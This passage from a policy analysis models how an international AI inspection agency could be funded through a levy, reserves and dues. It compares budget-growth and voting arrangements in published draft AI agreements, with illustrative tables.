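The levy gives by far the largest budget, but only if AI investment keeps growing. Suppose the levy's base grows by 20% a year for five years and then shrinks by 20% a year for five. Levy income rises from $50 million to $124 million and then falls to $41 million. If the guaranteed floor is $50 million, members owe $9 million in dues in the tenth year. If the member that pays 25% of the levy also leaves, the levy brings in $31 million and the remaining members owe $19 million.

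This floor takes effect only in the tenth year, when income drops to $50 million. By then the agency has lost well over half of its peak income. The floor would keep the agency open but would not protect most of the staff it hired during the boom.

The agency would be more stable if its spending rose by only 5% a year in real terms and it saved the rest. With the same rise and fall in the levy, and savings that just keep up with inflation, the figures in millions of dollars would be:

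| Year | Levy income | Spending | Savings at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 53 | 8 |
| 3 | 86 | 58 | 53 |
| 5 | 124 | 64 | 156 |
| 7 | 80 | 70 | 198 |
| 10 | 41 | 81 | 121 |

Spending grows every year, and the agency still has $121 million left at the end. The main risk is political pressure to suspend the levy. In year 7 the agency has savings worth almost three years of spending, just as the industry that pays the levy is shrinking. Companies would ask governments to suspend the levy, and the history of the coal and steel levy suggests that governments might agree.

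### The trade-off between joining and growth

Governments may refuse to join an agency whose budget can rise without their consent. Curl notes that governments dislike recurring expenses they do not directly control. They are also cutting back elsewhere, and the OECD projects that contributions to multilateral development organizations will fall by 23% to 30% between 2023 and 2027.

Published drafts of AI agreements resolve this trade-off very differently. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, every member has one vote on the budget, so the United States and China could owe money for a budget they both opposed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a closely related draft, charges only the members of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, and requires them to agree on the budget.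 Other countries could join for free. But either of those two countries could stop all growth, and if they split the cost equally, one late payment would halve the agency's income. The draft article has no fallback budget.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a different kind of organization, a joint project to build AI that can do nearly all economically useful work. Members would invest in it, share the profits, and vote in proportion to their investment, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, and the listed exceptions do not include the budget, so the United States could presumably set it alone. That should make it easier for the United States to join, but it should also deter anyone who wants a say in what the project costs.

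An inspectorate can lose more from a missing member than it gains from faster growth. Suppose an agency would have a budget of $50 million with no real growth, but a guarantee of 5% real growth a year keeps out a government that would have paid 25% of that budget. The agency then starts with $37.5 million and needs about six years to reach $50 million. If the guarantee keeps out two such governments, it needs about 14 years. If the two are the United States and China, the agency also cannot inspect the countries with about 82% of the world's AI computing, whatever its budget.

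Founders should therefore be willing to give up some growth to bring in these two countries. They have several ways to do it, with these illustrative results in real terms:

| Compromise | Who can stop an increase | Budget after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation adjustment only, with any real growth by consensus | Any member | $50 million if one member always objects |
| Automatic 5% real growth for five years, then consensus | Any member, from the sixth year | $64 million if one member then always objects |
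| Automatic 5% real growth, but members can opt out of paying for it | Nobody, but each member can refuse its own share | $66 million if members that pay half of the dues opt out |
| Automatic 5% real growth until the budget has doubled, unless members block it | A majority of members, or members that pay more than half of the dues | $81 million if nobody blocks it |

A five-year trial lets governments see what the agency does with the money before they commit to more. But the agency would then face its hardest negotiation in a fixed year, whatever the politics at the time. Allowing governments to opt out keeps reluctant ones in the agency, but it rewards those who let others pay, and more members would probably opt out each year.

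Bounded automatic growth, the last of the four versions, seems the best. With the United States and China both at the 25% cap, neither could block an increase alone, but to block one together they would need only one more member. They would give up their individual vetoes but keep strong protection against a majority of small payers. The limit also lets a finance ministry calculate the most it could owe unless it agreed to more. A member at the cap would start at $12.5 million a year, reach at most $20.4 million after ten years, and stop at $25 million in real terms when the budget had doubled. By comparison, the United States already owes the IAEA more than $100 million a year.

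Because the sums are this small, governments would probably object more to the precedent than to the cost, as some did at the WHO. The founders could address that objection by creating the agency outside the UN system, as the OPCW's founders did. National parliaments would also still control actual payments, so the clause could settle how much the United States owed but not when it paid.

The founders will probably get some of the numbers wrong, since nobody can know yet whether 5% is the right rate for an agency that inspects AI developers. If they write the rate into the charter, correcting it could take decades, as amendments at the IAEA have. They could instead put the rate, the workload measure and the size of the reserve in an annex that two-thirds of the members can change without ratification. A hostile coalition could use the same procedure to cut the rate to zero, but it would need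 twice as many votes as it takes to block a budget increase at the IAEA.
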